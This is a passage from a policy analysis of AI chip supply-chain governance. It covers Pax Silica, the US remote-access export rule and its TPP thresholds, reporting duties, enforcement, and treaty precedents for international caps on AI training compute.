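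The main attempt so far to manage this dependence is Pax Silica, a partnership led by the US State Department that covers AI supply chains from minerals and energy to finished data centres. Seven countries signed its founding declaration in December 2025, and 25 had signed by August 2026 (ITIF, *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution*, 2026). The Netherlands and the European Commission joined in June 2026 (CNA, *EU joins US-led 'Pax Silica' on securing AI, chip supply chains*). The declaration is non-binding (AsiaOne, *Singapore joins US-led multilateral 'Pax Silica' partnership on artificial intelligence*).

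On 15 November 2026, ten of the participants signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity: Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) gives the full text. The signatories agree that they share the task of protecting sensitive technology and the infrastructure that AI supply chains rely on, such as ports, energy systems and communications networks. Sensitive technology means goods, software, knowledge and production equipment that could give hostile actors a military advantage or undue economic leverage.

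The signatories also resolved to set up working groups, and the State Department proposed five, to cover innovation policy, the use of AI in important industries, supply chain cooperation, secure industrial hubs, and the security of AI itself. Participants discussed what the groups could achieve in the next six months, according to WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026). But the declaration has no budget or production targets, and it doesn't require anyone to share chips or memory in a shortage. In a shortage, every member would rather keep its own supplies, so the working groups would need to agree beforehand on how to divide them.

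Taiwan, home of TSMC, and the Netherlands, home of ASML, were important absences from the list of signatories. News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) reported that the Netherlands, Germany, Sweden and the European Commission were expected to sign the following week.

The funding is also uncertain. In March the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but public records don't show how much Congress has provided, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). Even the full $250 million would be less than 4 percent of TSMC's award for Arizona.

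China objected the day after the signing. Its foreign ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, called AI a shared asset of humanity and said there should be no "drawing lines along ideological differences or forming exclusive groupings", as Tseng (2026) reported in *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*. The declaration doesn't name China. When Pax Silica began, the State Department said it wasn't meant to isolate any one country, according to VOA (2026). That is hard to accept completely, since on the day of the signing the Commerce Department released its rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries.

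China has a stronger complaint about pressure on countries that want to work with both sides. In August, its foreign ministry was asked about reports that Washington planned to warn signatories of a separate American statement on AI against joining incompatible initiatives. The ministry replied that countries should be free to choose their partners, according to Sajid (2026), in *China says nations free to choose AI models*. But China is building a group too. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. China's own pressure on buyers and its rare-earth restrictions also give other countries good reason to want alternatives.

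Some Europeans worry more about the United States. *La Unión Europea se une a la Pax Silica* (2026), an article from the French outlet Mediapart republished by infoLibre, calls the EU's membership an advanced form of vassalage. This seems exaggerated for a non-binding declaration, particularly as ASML gives Europe something every other member needs. Still, European countries that avoid Chinese suppliers will often end up buying from American ones, and Pax Silica doesn't guarantee them supply if an American president changes his mind.

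### Why fewer factories are easier to track

The concentration of suppliers makes countries vulnerable, but it also makes AI chips easier to track. Koopmanschap and Barten propose following every new AI chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to its installation in a monitored data centre. They think this is technically feasible because so few companies make the chips, the memory and the chipmaking machines. Governments could halt production if tracking failed. A factory for leading AI chips is currently too large and complex to build in secret.

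This argument covers only what is technically possible. Tracking at TSMC would also need Taiwan's cooperation, and it would miss the millions of chips that companies have already sold.

Outsiders can more easily infer from trade data who is buying a component when few factories could use it. Recent data showed about $1.3 billion of high-bandwidth memory going to Malaysia, while shipments to Taiwan fell below $3 billion. According to 世界新聞網's *台積CoWoS爆單 英特爾支援 打破生態系慣例*, analysts concluded that Intel's Malaysian plant was probably packaging chips for TSMC's customers, because no other plant there seemed able to use so much of this memory.

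Spreading production across more plants also makes it harder to be sure that nobody has diverted any chips, because inspectors have more counts to get right. As an illustration, assume that inspectors have a 99 percent chance of getting a complete count at any one packaging plant in a year, and that mistakes at different plants are unrelated. The chance that every count is complete is then 94 percent with six plants (0.99⁶) and 74 percent with 30.

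How much harder new plants make tracking depends on who owns them and where they are. A second TSMC site, in Arizona, protects supply against a war over Taiwan and makes tracking only slightly harder, because the same company can keep the same records under a government that is likely to cooperate. Ten new companies in ten countries would do more to reduce prices and the power of the leading firms, but inspectors would need ten sets of agreements. It makes sense for a government that cares about both secure supply and tracking to start with second sites for existing producers. This leaves the leading firms as powerful as before, so competition authorities would still need to address that power.

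Better cargo records could recover some of the lost traceability. The State Department has proposed spending up to $50 million on a system called the Silicon Highway, which would use cryptography to verify shipments, starting in Panama. Bureaucracy Times raises questions about who could see the data and how companies could correct errors. Other countries may also hesitate to give the United States detailed records of their trade, since the records would show where a supply chain is easiest to disrupt.

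Chip production is hardest to monitor when it moves to a country that doesn't want it counted. Estimates of how many AI chips Huawei made in 2025 already differ by a factor of four. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest tracking chip-making equipment as well as chips. This would help with future factories, but less with SMIC, which already makes advanced chips on machines older than ASML's EUV models. American restrictions limit how much computing capacity China has today, but they also encourage it to build a separate supply chain that will be much harder for outsiders to monitor.

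## Monitoring through reporting duties, export licences and customer checks

Tracking new chips from the factory shows who bought them, but not who uses them afterwards. To learn that, a government has to ask companies. Chip sellers know how many chips they shipped and to whom. Cloud companies know who rents the chips and for how long, though often not what for. Developers know what they are training, but they have good commercial reasons to keep it secret. The United States first planned to question developers, but it now relies mostly on chip sellers, who have to question their customers.

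### The American proposal of September 2024

In September 2024 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed that companies with the largest AI projects report to it every quarter. The duty would have covered any American company that was training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations or planned to within six months. It would also have covered clusters that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second and whose machines exchanged data at more than 300 gigabits per second. Companies would have told BIS about their training runs, who held the model's weights, how the weights were protected and the results of safety tests.

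The cluster threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second was very high, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s at 8 bits or about 100,000 at 16 bits. BIS expected no more than 15 companies to exceed the thresholds. This would have kept the scheme cheap, but the government would have learned nothing from it about the many clusters with a few thousand chips.

The proposal never took effect. It implemented President Biden's October 2023 order, which President Trump revoked before BIS had finished the rule. A separate proposal from January 2024 would have made American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who trained powerful models. BIS hadn't finished that rule either when Biden left office.

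### Reporting duties in the United States, the EU and China

| Rule | Who has to act | Trigger | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US proposal of September 2024 | Developers and cluster owners | 10²⁶ operations, or 10²⁰ per second | Never took effect |
| California's frontier AI law | Developers | 10²⁶ operations | In force since January 2026 |
| EU AI Act | Developers | 10²⁵ operations | In force for these models since August 2025 |
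| China's generative AI rules | Companies that offer AI to the public | Ability to influence public opinion | In force since August 2023 |
| US remote access rule | Chip sellers and foreign data centres | More than 12 million TPP for certain customers | In force since November 2026 |

In the EU, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training has used or will use more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must also document the computing and energy used in training. California requires developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, but it doesn't require them to report how many chips they have.

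Chinese rules depend on who will use a model, not on how much computing went into it. If a service could influence public opinion, the company has to register it and assess its security before offering it to the public. A company that trains a huge model only for its own research doesn't have to do either. But the government can learn about capacity in other ways, such as through the national platform that connects much of the country's AI compute.

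All these rules on developers rely on the developer to add up its own computing operations, which weakens them as a way to monitor capacity. A regulator can check the total against the size of the cluster and the length of the training run only if it knows which cluster the developer used. Cloud companies could supply that information, but none of the rules on developers in the table requires them to.

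### The AI Diffusion Rule

Export licences let the US government get information from companies abroad, because those companies need American chips. At the end of September 2024 it created a scheme for trusted foreign data centres. According to Capacity Media's *What is the impact of export control regulations on US data centres?*, to import chips without a licence for each order, a data centre had to give the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) a list of its customers, send periodic reports and accept on-site inspections.

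In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration went much further with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required a licence for advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), 18 allies could have bought the chips without a licence. Countries under an American arms embargo, including China, could not have bought any.

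All other countries, including India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates, would have had a national cap. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) compares this to the rationing system the Allies used in the First World War. A company could have avoided the cap by meeting strict security and reporting conditions. A big American cloud company that met them could have built data centres around the world, as long as it kept at least 75 percent of its controlled chips in the United States and certain allied and partner countries.

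Industry and several allies protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration said it wouldn't enforce the rule. The administration took a year and a half to issue a replacement. Meanwhile, Chinese companies couldn't legally buy the best American chips, but they could apparently rent them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how chip imports rose as a result in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, where new data centres served Chinese customers.

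### How the remote access rule works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the new rule on 15 November 2026, and it took effect four days later. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for advanced AI. The rule is "interim final", meaning it already applies while BIS takes comments, in this case until 19 January 2027.

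A seller first has to find out who will use the chips. The rule covers customers whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. It therefore covers a Dutch subsidiary of a Chinese group. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) puts the number of countries at 22, including Russia, Iran and North Korea, though in practice the rule is mostly about China.

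The seller must then add up the computing power these customers can use. It needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a foreign data centre that gives these customers access to more than 12 million TPP. Only their share of a site's computing power counts, so a site with 50,000 H100s can rent 400 to a Chinese company without passing the threshold.

Separate data centres count together if they are "linked", meaning that they share resources and workloads as a whole. Digital links are enough, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Computing that reaches a Chinese company through someone else also counts. For example, Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that a seller needs a licence if it has reason to know that the data centre's customer is training models for a Chinese company.

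In export law, "knowing" includes being aware that something is highly probable, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Sellers also can't avoid knowledge by not asking. They must find out what checks the data centre makes on its customers, including whether anyone in China directly or indirectly owns or controls them, and keep records of the answers.

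If the data centre can't or won't answer, a careful seller won't ship. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reads the rule as presuming that the seller then knows of a violation, while National Law Review calls the lack of an answer a red flag that the seller must resolve.

The duty continues after delivery. A data centre operator that buys chips for German customers and later rents them to a Chinese company needs permission before it crosses the threshold, even though the chips haven't moved. Sellers that ship without a licence have to warn the buyer about this requirement.

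Data centres that were already above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence if they want to keep serving these customers. Those that keep serving them without one could "face future export restrictions". This is a serious threat to a company that plans to buy new chips every few years, even if American courts could not easily punish the company.

The rule exempts computing that customers use only for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content in services such as online shops and video apps. The seller has to report the arrangement to BIS. The exemption doesn't extend to systems that include generative models, according to Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026). This boundary is hard to check from outside because the same chips can both rank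 videos and train language models.

Under a separate part of the rule, advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence whatever their use. BIS sees a high risk that buyers in these countries will pass chips on illegally. Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt, provided the supplier sends BIS a monthly report with detailed product information. The commerce secretary can add more countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser.

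The rule is patchy as a monitoring system. BIS will receive the monthly reports, the reports on recommender systems and companies' licence applications. Sellers and data centres will keep most of the information about customers unless BIS asks for it. Data centres inside the United States don't have to do anything new. ChinaTalk points out that a Chinese company can still rent chips in Virginia, but expects the government to clarify this.

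### Two linked sites with 400 chips each

Suppose a cloud company has two data centres outside the five named countries and rents 400 H100s at each to the same Chinese company. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so each site has a total TPP of about 6.3 million (400 × 15,832), well below the threshold. If the sites are linked, their combined TPP is about 12.7 million, and the supplier needs a licence. At most 757 of the 800 chips would fit under the threshold.

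| Who uses the 400 H100s at each site | Are the sites linked? | TPP that counts | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Chinese company at both | No | 6.3 million at each | No |
| The Chinese company at both | Yes | 12.7 million | Yes |
| The Chinese company at one, a Norwegian company at the other | Yes | 6.3 million | No |
| The same, but the Norwegian company is training a model for the Chinese one | Yes | 12.7 million | Yes |
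| The Chinese company at both, only to recommend videos | Yes | Exempt | No, but the seller must report it |

The fourth row shows why the checks are demanding. The cloud company's customer is Norwegian, and the contract and the customer's ownership may show no link to China. If both sites were in Malaysia, the chips would need a licence in every row unless the buyer had an American parent.

The threshold is low compared with those in the other rules. A cluster of 12 million TPP running at 40 percent of its 8-bit speed for 90 days would perform about 4.7 × 10²⁴ operations, less than half the amount that triggers notification in the EU. WilmerHale calls the threshold low compared with the AI Diffusion Rule, which let a seller send each recipient 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. That comparison is a little unfair, because the older limit applied to everything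 a recipient bought, while the new threshold applies only to what certain customers use.

### Does the rule cover the United Arab Emirates?

Law firms disagree about whether a new licence requirement applies to the UAE. Holland & Knight list it as a sixth country, except for transactions that involve only preapproved entities. Morrison Foerster, WilmerHale and A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) list five countries and leave the UAE out.

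The summary at the start of the rule itself, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), also singles out only five countries for diversion risk, and the UAE is not among them. But a summary can omit details, and Holland & Knight's description of the exception is too specific to dismiss as a mistake.

Both accounts may be right. The UAE used to belong to a group of countries that needed licences for advanced chips anyway. In July 2026 the Commerce Department loosened its controls, a step towards letting the Emirati government get AI chips without a licence, according to Hawkins (2026), in *Commerce loosens export curbs on UAE, teeing up more high-tech sales*. The November rule restored older requirements for several groups of countries, so it may have needed a special provision to keep the UAE's preapproved buyers exempt while still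 covering other buyers there.

That is only a guess, and the answer depends on the amended section 742.6 of the export regulations. A company that wants to ship to the UAE should ask BIS before relying on either reading. The remote access threshold applies in the UAE either way, because it covers data centres in every foreign country.

### Selling chips to China directly

The November rule restricts renting, but the January 2026 rule allows some sales. Until then, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumed that it would refuse licences to export advanced chips to China. It now reviews applications case by case for the H200 and other chips below its performance ceilings.

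Exports of a chip to China are limited to half of what the seller has shipped to American customers, so the limit rises whenever Americans buy more. If American customers have received 600,000 H200s, China can get up to 300,000. The limit therefore protects the American lead in that chip but sets no fixed maximum for China's total. The seller also has to show that the exports won't take factory capacity away from chips for American customers.

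An independent laboratory tests each shipment, which should stop a seller from sending a faster chip under the name of a permitted one. The Chinese buyer has to screen its remote users, and the licence application has to list those in China, Russia, Iran and five other places, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. But once the chips are in China, American officials mostly have to trust the buyer's checks.

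The United States is making it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips that it is willing to sell them, partly because renting also gave them access to better chips. A standalone B200 has a TPP of about 36,400, far above the January ceiling of 21,000, so BIS wouldn't normally allow its export to China, but a Chinese company could rent one in Malaysia. Renting also had no volume limit.

The government has also been cautious about Chinese-owned data centres abroad. ChinaTalk, citing a disclosure by the House of Representatives, reports that ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own sites in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and that BIS returned all the applications without action.

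### How much could the rule delay China?

ChinaTalk's main estimate is that the remote access rule extends the United States' lead by six months, meaning that the computing available to Chinese companies would reach a given level six months later than without the rule.

The model counts only clusters of more than 2,000 chips, because training the most advanced AI takes large clusters. By this measure, rented chips make up about a third of China's usable computing, equivalent to roughly 1.2 million H100s. Their share of all Chinese AI compute is lower, about a fifth, because rented clusters tend to be larger than domestic ones. ChinaTalk says these numbers are illustrative. In April it estimated the rented share of all Chinese compute at more than a third, much higher than the new model's estimate.

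The delay depends mostly on how much rented computing the rule stops. Each additional 10 percentage points stopped delays China by a bit more than a month by the end of 2028. If the effect is roughly linear, stopping 20 percent would delay China by a little over two months, and a six-month delay would require stopping somewhat less than 60 percent.

BIS could easily let much of the rented computing escape the rule by interpreting the recommender exemption generously. Of the overseas computing that Epoch AI tracks at sites with links to Chinese tenants, about 94 percent is at three sites in Johor, Malaysia. DayOne runs the two largest and gets 69 percent of its revenue from a company with a leading short-video platform. ChinaTalk thinks the company is probably ByteDance. Recommending videos is a large part of such a company's work, so BIS could accept that most of those chips only recommend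 videos.

The concentration in Johor also makes enforcement easier, because officials could learn a lot by inspecting three sites. Companies may comply before anyone forces them to. In early November, for example, Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent after American officials expressed concern.

Even if the estimate of the delay in computing is accurate, the delay in AI would be shorter, because Chinese developers can learn from published American work, train their models on the outputs of American ones or benefit from stolen weights, as ChinaTalk acknowledges. They still need computing to serve users, though, and the threshold is low enough to restrict that use too. The estimate is most useful for showing that the quality of enforcement matters more than almost anything else in the rule.

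### Is the rule lawful?

BIS said in advisory opinions in 2009 and 2014 that renting out computing was not an export, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). It reasoned that a cloud company doesn't send the user any hardware, software or technology. BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it power over cloud access. The House passed the bill by a large majority in January 2026, according to *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* (Li, 2026), but it hasn't become law. WilmerHale therefore questions whether BIS has the authority to impose every part of the rule.

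In the rule's defence, it mainly restricts exports of chips for a particular use, which export law has long allowed BIS to do. This argument works well for new shipments but less well for chips that a foreign company already owns, because BIS has to treat a new customer logging in as a "transfer" of a chip that stays where it is. Challenging the rule in court would be difficult, since Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the usual law on suing agencies. Passing the bill would settle most of the question of BIS's authority.

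BIS's claims about the past are harder to defend. Since October 2023 the regulations have required a licence for chips "for an entity" with headquarters in China. BIS now says that this always included data centres where a Chinese company was the buyer or used more than half of the computing, and it wants violators to report themselves. Morrison Foerster call the government's statements about earlier projects contestable. Companies that relied on BIS's published advice have a reasonable complaint. Some may now hesitate to share information that could incriminate them, which would weaken a system that depends on companies' answers.

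### Cost, allies and China's objections

BIS expects only about a hundred more licence applications a year. Most of the cost will come from the checks, because a seller has to question a data centre operator even if the operator turns out to have no Chinese customers. Holland & Knight expect a significant new burden for chip designers, factories, exporters and cloud companies. Large companies already have staff for this, but sellers may prefer not to deal with a small cloud company in a country such as Kenya.

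The rule also tightens checks on chip factories. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires a factory to assume that an advanced chip is a restricted AI chip unless the factory can show otherwise, and it removes some of the ways to show this. ChinaTalk, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that TSMC and Samsung have begun to pause shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and phone makers such as Xiaomi. Phone chips are not the target, so delaying them disrupts business without much security benefit.

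Some US partners have reason to feel badly treated. Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration on AI supply chains the same day BIS released a rule naming it as a diversion risk. Israel also signed, but Holland & Knight note that Israeli chip designers can't get the "authorized" status that would let factories ship their chips more easily, so those without separate approval face immediate disruption. BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tougher export rules.

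In the administration's defence, the AI Diffusion Rule would have capped far more countries, and the five can still get as many chips as they like through American companies. But this gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones, which governments that want their own computing capacity may see as the purpose of the newer rule. Licences are also less useful when BIS is slow to process them, and ChinaTalk says processing times have risen steeply in recent years.

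China has objected to American chip controls since they began, and in December 2022 it brought a case at the World Trade Organization, arguing that the United States was stretching the idea of national security to hold back Chinese companies and disrupt trade. The United States replies that each country decides for itself what its security requires. China can fairly point out that the new rule reaches into contracts between, for example, a Malaysian company that owns chips and a Chinese company that rents them. The United States can answer that the chips depend on American technology and that the buyer accepted conditions on their use. ChinaTalk suggests that Xi Jinping might not mind the rule, since Chinese companies that can't rent chips abroad would have more reason to buy from Huawei, which would fit Beijing's own limits on buying Nvidia chips.

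### Can BIS enforce it?

BIS had fewer than 600 staff in 2024 for all its work, from chips to chemicals. It can't regularly visit every foreign data centre, so it relies on tips, trade records, occasional inspections and the questions sellers ask their customers. The rule also ends the special authorisation for trusted data centres, according to Holland & Knight. That scheme gave BIS customer lists and inspections in return for easier imports.

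The Megaspeed case shows what customer checks might miss. The Commerce and Justice Departments have confirmed a criminal investigation into Megaspeed, a cloud company. Its reported purchases of Nvidia chips come to $7.5 billion or more, and at one stage it was going to rent 68.4 megawatts of data-centre capacity in Malaysia. Restricted Chinese companies are suspected of having benefited from the chips, but an investigation is not a finding of guilt. A seller's questionnaire may not reveal much if a customer is willing to lie.

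Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would require mechanisms on chips to help show where they are. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) opposes it, arguing that such features are untested and could damage trust in American chips. Knowing a chip's location would help against smuggling, but it wouldn't show who is renting the chip.

Enforcement may depend more on political will than on staff. ChinaTalk reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick faces accusations of stalling an earlier crackdown on diversion, and it doubts whether his department will enforce a rule written by the Treasury and the National Security Council. The first real test will come after 17 February 2027, when BIS has to decide how to treat data centres that still serve large Chinese customers without a licence. Denying one of them new chips would probably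 persuade many others to answer their suppliers' questions.

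## Setting limits on capacity: precedents and proposals

American export controls limit the computing capacity that other countries can get. No country has yet agreed to an international limit on its own AI training, though several groups of researchers have drafted agreements that would set one. Governments have accepted limits on warships, nuclear material and chemicals. How well those limits worked depended a lot on what the agreements counted and who could check compliance.

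| Agreement | What it counted | Main limit | How breaches came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Tons of warship | 525,000 tons of battleships each for Britain and the United States | Partly by accident |
| Nuclear safeguards, since 1970 | Kilograms of uranium and plutonium | No weapons, but no cap on civilian amounts | Inspectors' samples, spies and exiles |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1975 | Nothing | A complete ban | A leak and a defector |
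| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997 | Chemicals and the plants that make them | No weapons | Attacks, and gaps in declarations |
| Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | Centrifuges and enriched uranium | 6,104 centrifuges and 300 kilograms | Iran announced them and inspectors confirmed them |

### Warship tonnage

The Washington Naval Treaty limited the total weight of five powers' battleships and battlecruisers to 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. No such ship could exceed 35,000 tons. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) points out that the treaty listed by name dozens of large ships that naval powers had to scrap. Governments have therefore sometimes accepted limits below their existing capacity.

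The negotiators also had to agree on how to weigh a ship. They chose its weight when ready for sea, but without fuel or reserve water for the boilers. An agreement on AI would need a similar definition for chips, because a chip's rated speed depends heavily on the number format used.

The treaty had no inspections, so although a battleship would have been very hard to build in secret, it was easier to lie about a ship's weight. Italy built heavy cruisers that exceeded the 10,000-ton limit, and the British found out when one, the Gorizia, needed repairs at Gibraltar in 1936. Similarly, outsiders can see that a large data centre exists but may badly misjudge what is inside.

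The treaty also shifted the competition to other types of ship. It limited the size of each cruiser but not the number, so navies built many cruisers of about 10,000 tons until a second treaty limited those in 1930. If training were limited, AI developers would probably similarly put more effort into whatever the limit left out, such as better data or more computing each time a model answers a question. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, which ended two years later.

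### Uranium, plutonium and centrifuges

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to make them and agree to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear material. The treaty has 191 members, and the agency monitors more than 700 declared facilities.

The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as roughly enough for one bomb. Inspectors take what a plant had at the start of a period, add what it received, subtract what it sent out and compare the result with what is there. In large plants, a lot of missing material could go unnoticed because of small measurement errors. If a plant handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 percent, 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs, could disappear without a clear discrepancy.

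Chips are easier to count than plutonium because they are separate objects that can carry serial numbers. But nobody knows how many chips it takes to build a dangerous AI system, so AI has no equivalent of the 8 kilograms of plutonium that the International Atomic Energy Agency treats as enough for a bomb.

IAEA inspectors have been better at checking what states declare than at finding what states hide. In 1992 their samples showed that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. But only after the 1991 Gulf War did they learn that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme, some of it at a complex they had been visiting. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) credits the IAEA with uncovering Iran's secret enrichment in the early 2000s. This slightly overstates the agency's role, because an Iranian opposition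 group had publicly named the Natanz site in August 2002, before inspectors went there.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is probably the closest precedent for limiting chips, because it limited machines as well as material. Iran agreed to cut its installed centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas, from about 19,000 to 6,104. It also agreed to cut its stockpile of low-enriched uranium from about 10 tonnes to 300 kilograms. These limits were meant to lengthen Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to produce enough material for one bomb, from two or three months to at least a year.

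Inspectors accurately documented the deal's collapse but couldn't prevent it. They confirmed that Iran was keeping to these limits, but the United States left the deal in 2018. In July 2019 Iran announced that it had exceeded the 300-kilogram limit, and the IAEA confirmed it the same day.

In an AI agreement, chips would correspond to centrifuges and trained models to enriched uranium. A country with a stock of low-enriched uranium has done much of the work towards a bomb, just as a developer with a good model has done much of the work towards a better model. The comparison fails in one important way, because anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them.

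### Chemicals and germs

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons in its 193 member states but allows the chemical industry to operate. It sorts chemicals by risk. Members must declare all production of nerve agents such as sarin, but a factory making phosgene, a poison gas that is also widely used in industry, has to declare it only if it makes more than 30 tonnes a year. Members have declared 97 former weapons plants and about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, and they finished destroying the declared weapons in 2023.

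Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons. Inspectors kept finding gaps in its declaration, and international investigators concluded that Syria used sarin again in 2017. The convention helped remove most of Syria's large arsenal, but not all of it.

Tiers like these would suit chips well, because most users would have little or no paperwork. However, compliance would be harder to check than it is for chemicals. A chemist can recognise sarin in a sample, but the same chips can do both permitted and forbidden work.

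The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections. The Soviet Union joined it and then expanded a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Negotiators later drafted an inspection system, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it wouldn't catch cheats and would put companies' secrets at risk.

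Training a leading AI model is currently more like enriching uranium than growing bacteria, because it takes thousands of expensive machines from a few suppliers. If a small room of chips were ever enough, inspectors would face much the same problem as in biology, where a weapons laboratory can look like any other laboratory.

### Four proposed limits

The proposals for AI differ by a factor of a thousand in how much training they would allow. An early proposal was Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). Koopmanschap and Barten compare the thresholds in several later ones, including *A Narrow Path* (2025), by Miotti and colleagues. The physicist Anthony Aguirre makes a similar case in his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025). The last column of the table assumes chips run at 40 percent of their rated 8-bit speed.

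| Proposal | Bans training above | Lighter duties start at | H100s that reach the ban in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ operations | 10²² (approval and monitoring) | about 160 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | None listed | about 1,600 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ (licence) | about 160,000 |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ (registration) | about 160,000 |

The second row is the least certain. Koopmanschap and Barten list 10²⁵ as a strict limit, but Al Ramiah and colleagues mention it only as an example of a ceiling that would trigger closer scrutiny. Pistillo and colleagues also prefer that use.

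Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at all mental tasks. They would allow training runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations only if the developer submitted its code and data beforehand and used approved methods. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to agree in writing. Owners could keep clusters larger than 16 H100-equivalents, but the clusters would have to be in declared facilities within 120 days.

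People could keep using existing models, including the 50 to 100 that had been trained with more than 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025. Developers could train them further with at most 10²³ operations. This limit is lower to address the enriched uranium problem, in which a developer that starts from a strong model needs much less computing to improve it.

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains why the main limit is so low. A training run of 10²⁴ operations costs about a million dollars and is slightly smaller than the one that produced DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024. MIRI doesn't think models of this size are dangerous yet, but it wants a wide margin because nobody knows how much computing a dangerous one would take, and because methods will have improved by the time any agreement takes effect.

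Aguirre would start with the United States. In an example from the appendixes to *Keep the Future Human*, the American government asks companies to stop training runs above 10²⁷ operations and says it may lift the pause if other countries don't follow. The countries that make advanced chips then negotiate an agreement and create an agency like the IAEA. Aguirre would also forbid any AI from running at more than 10²⁰ operations per second, about the speed of 50,000 H100s. This second limit addresses the cruiser problem, since developers who couldn't train a larger model might run a smaller one on more chips to get more out of it.

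Aguirre also counts computing more broadly than Scher and colleagues. Suppose a developer uses 10²³ operations to train a small model on text generated by a large model that took 10²⁶ operations to train. Aguirre would add the two, putting the small model's total at just over 10²⁶. Scher and colleagues define a training run as a process that adjusts a model's own parameters, so their draft would apparently count only the 10²³. Inspectors would still see the text, because developers would have to submit their training data, but negotiators would need to decide whether to include the large model's computing before choosing a numerical limit.

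Al Ramiah and colleagues also propose limiting how many advanced chips the world makes. Producing countries would agree on quotas and license their factories, as the US Drug Enforcement Administration sets yearly quotas for controlled medicines. This could slow the growth of AI, but it wouldn't enforce any of the limits in the table by itself, because the chips sold by the end of 2025 are enough for more than 120 simultaneous 90-day runs of 10²⁷ operations each.

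### What sixteen chips can do

The threshold of 16 H100s is the largest cluster that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored. It cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would own one. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. At 40 percent of that speed, 16 of them perform about 6.3 × 10¹⁵ operations per second:

16 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 ≈ 6.3 × 10¹⁵

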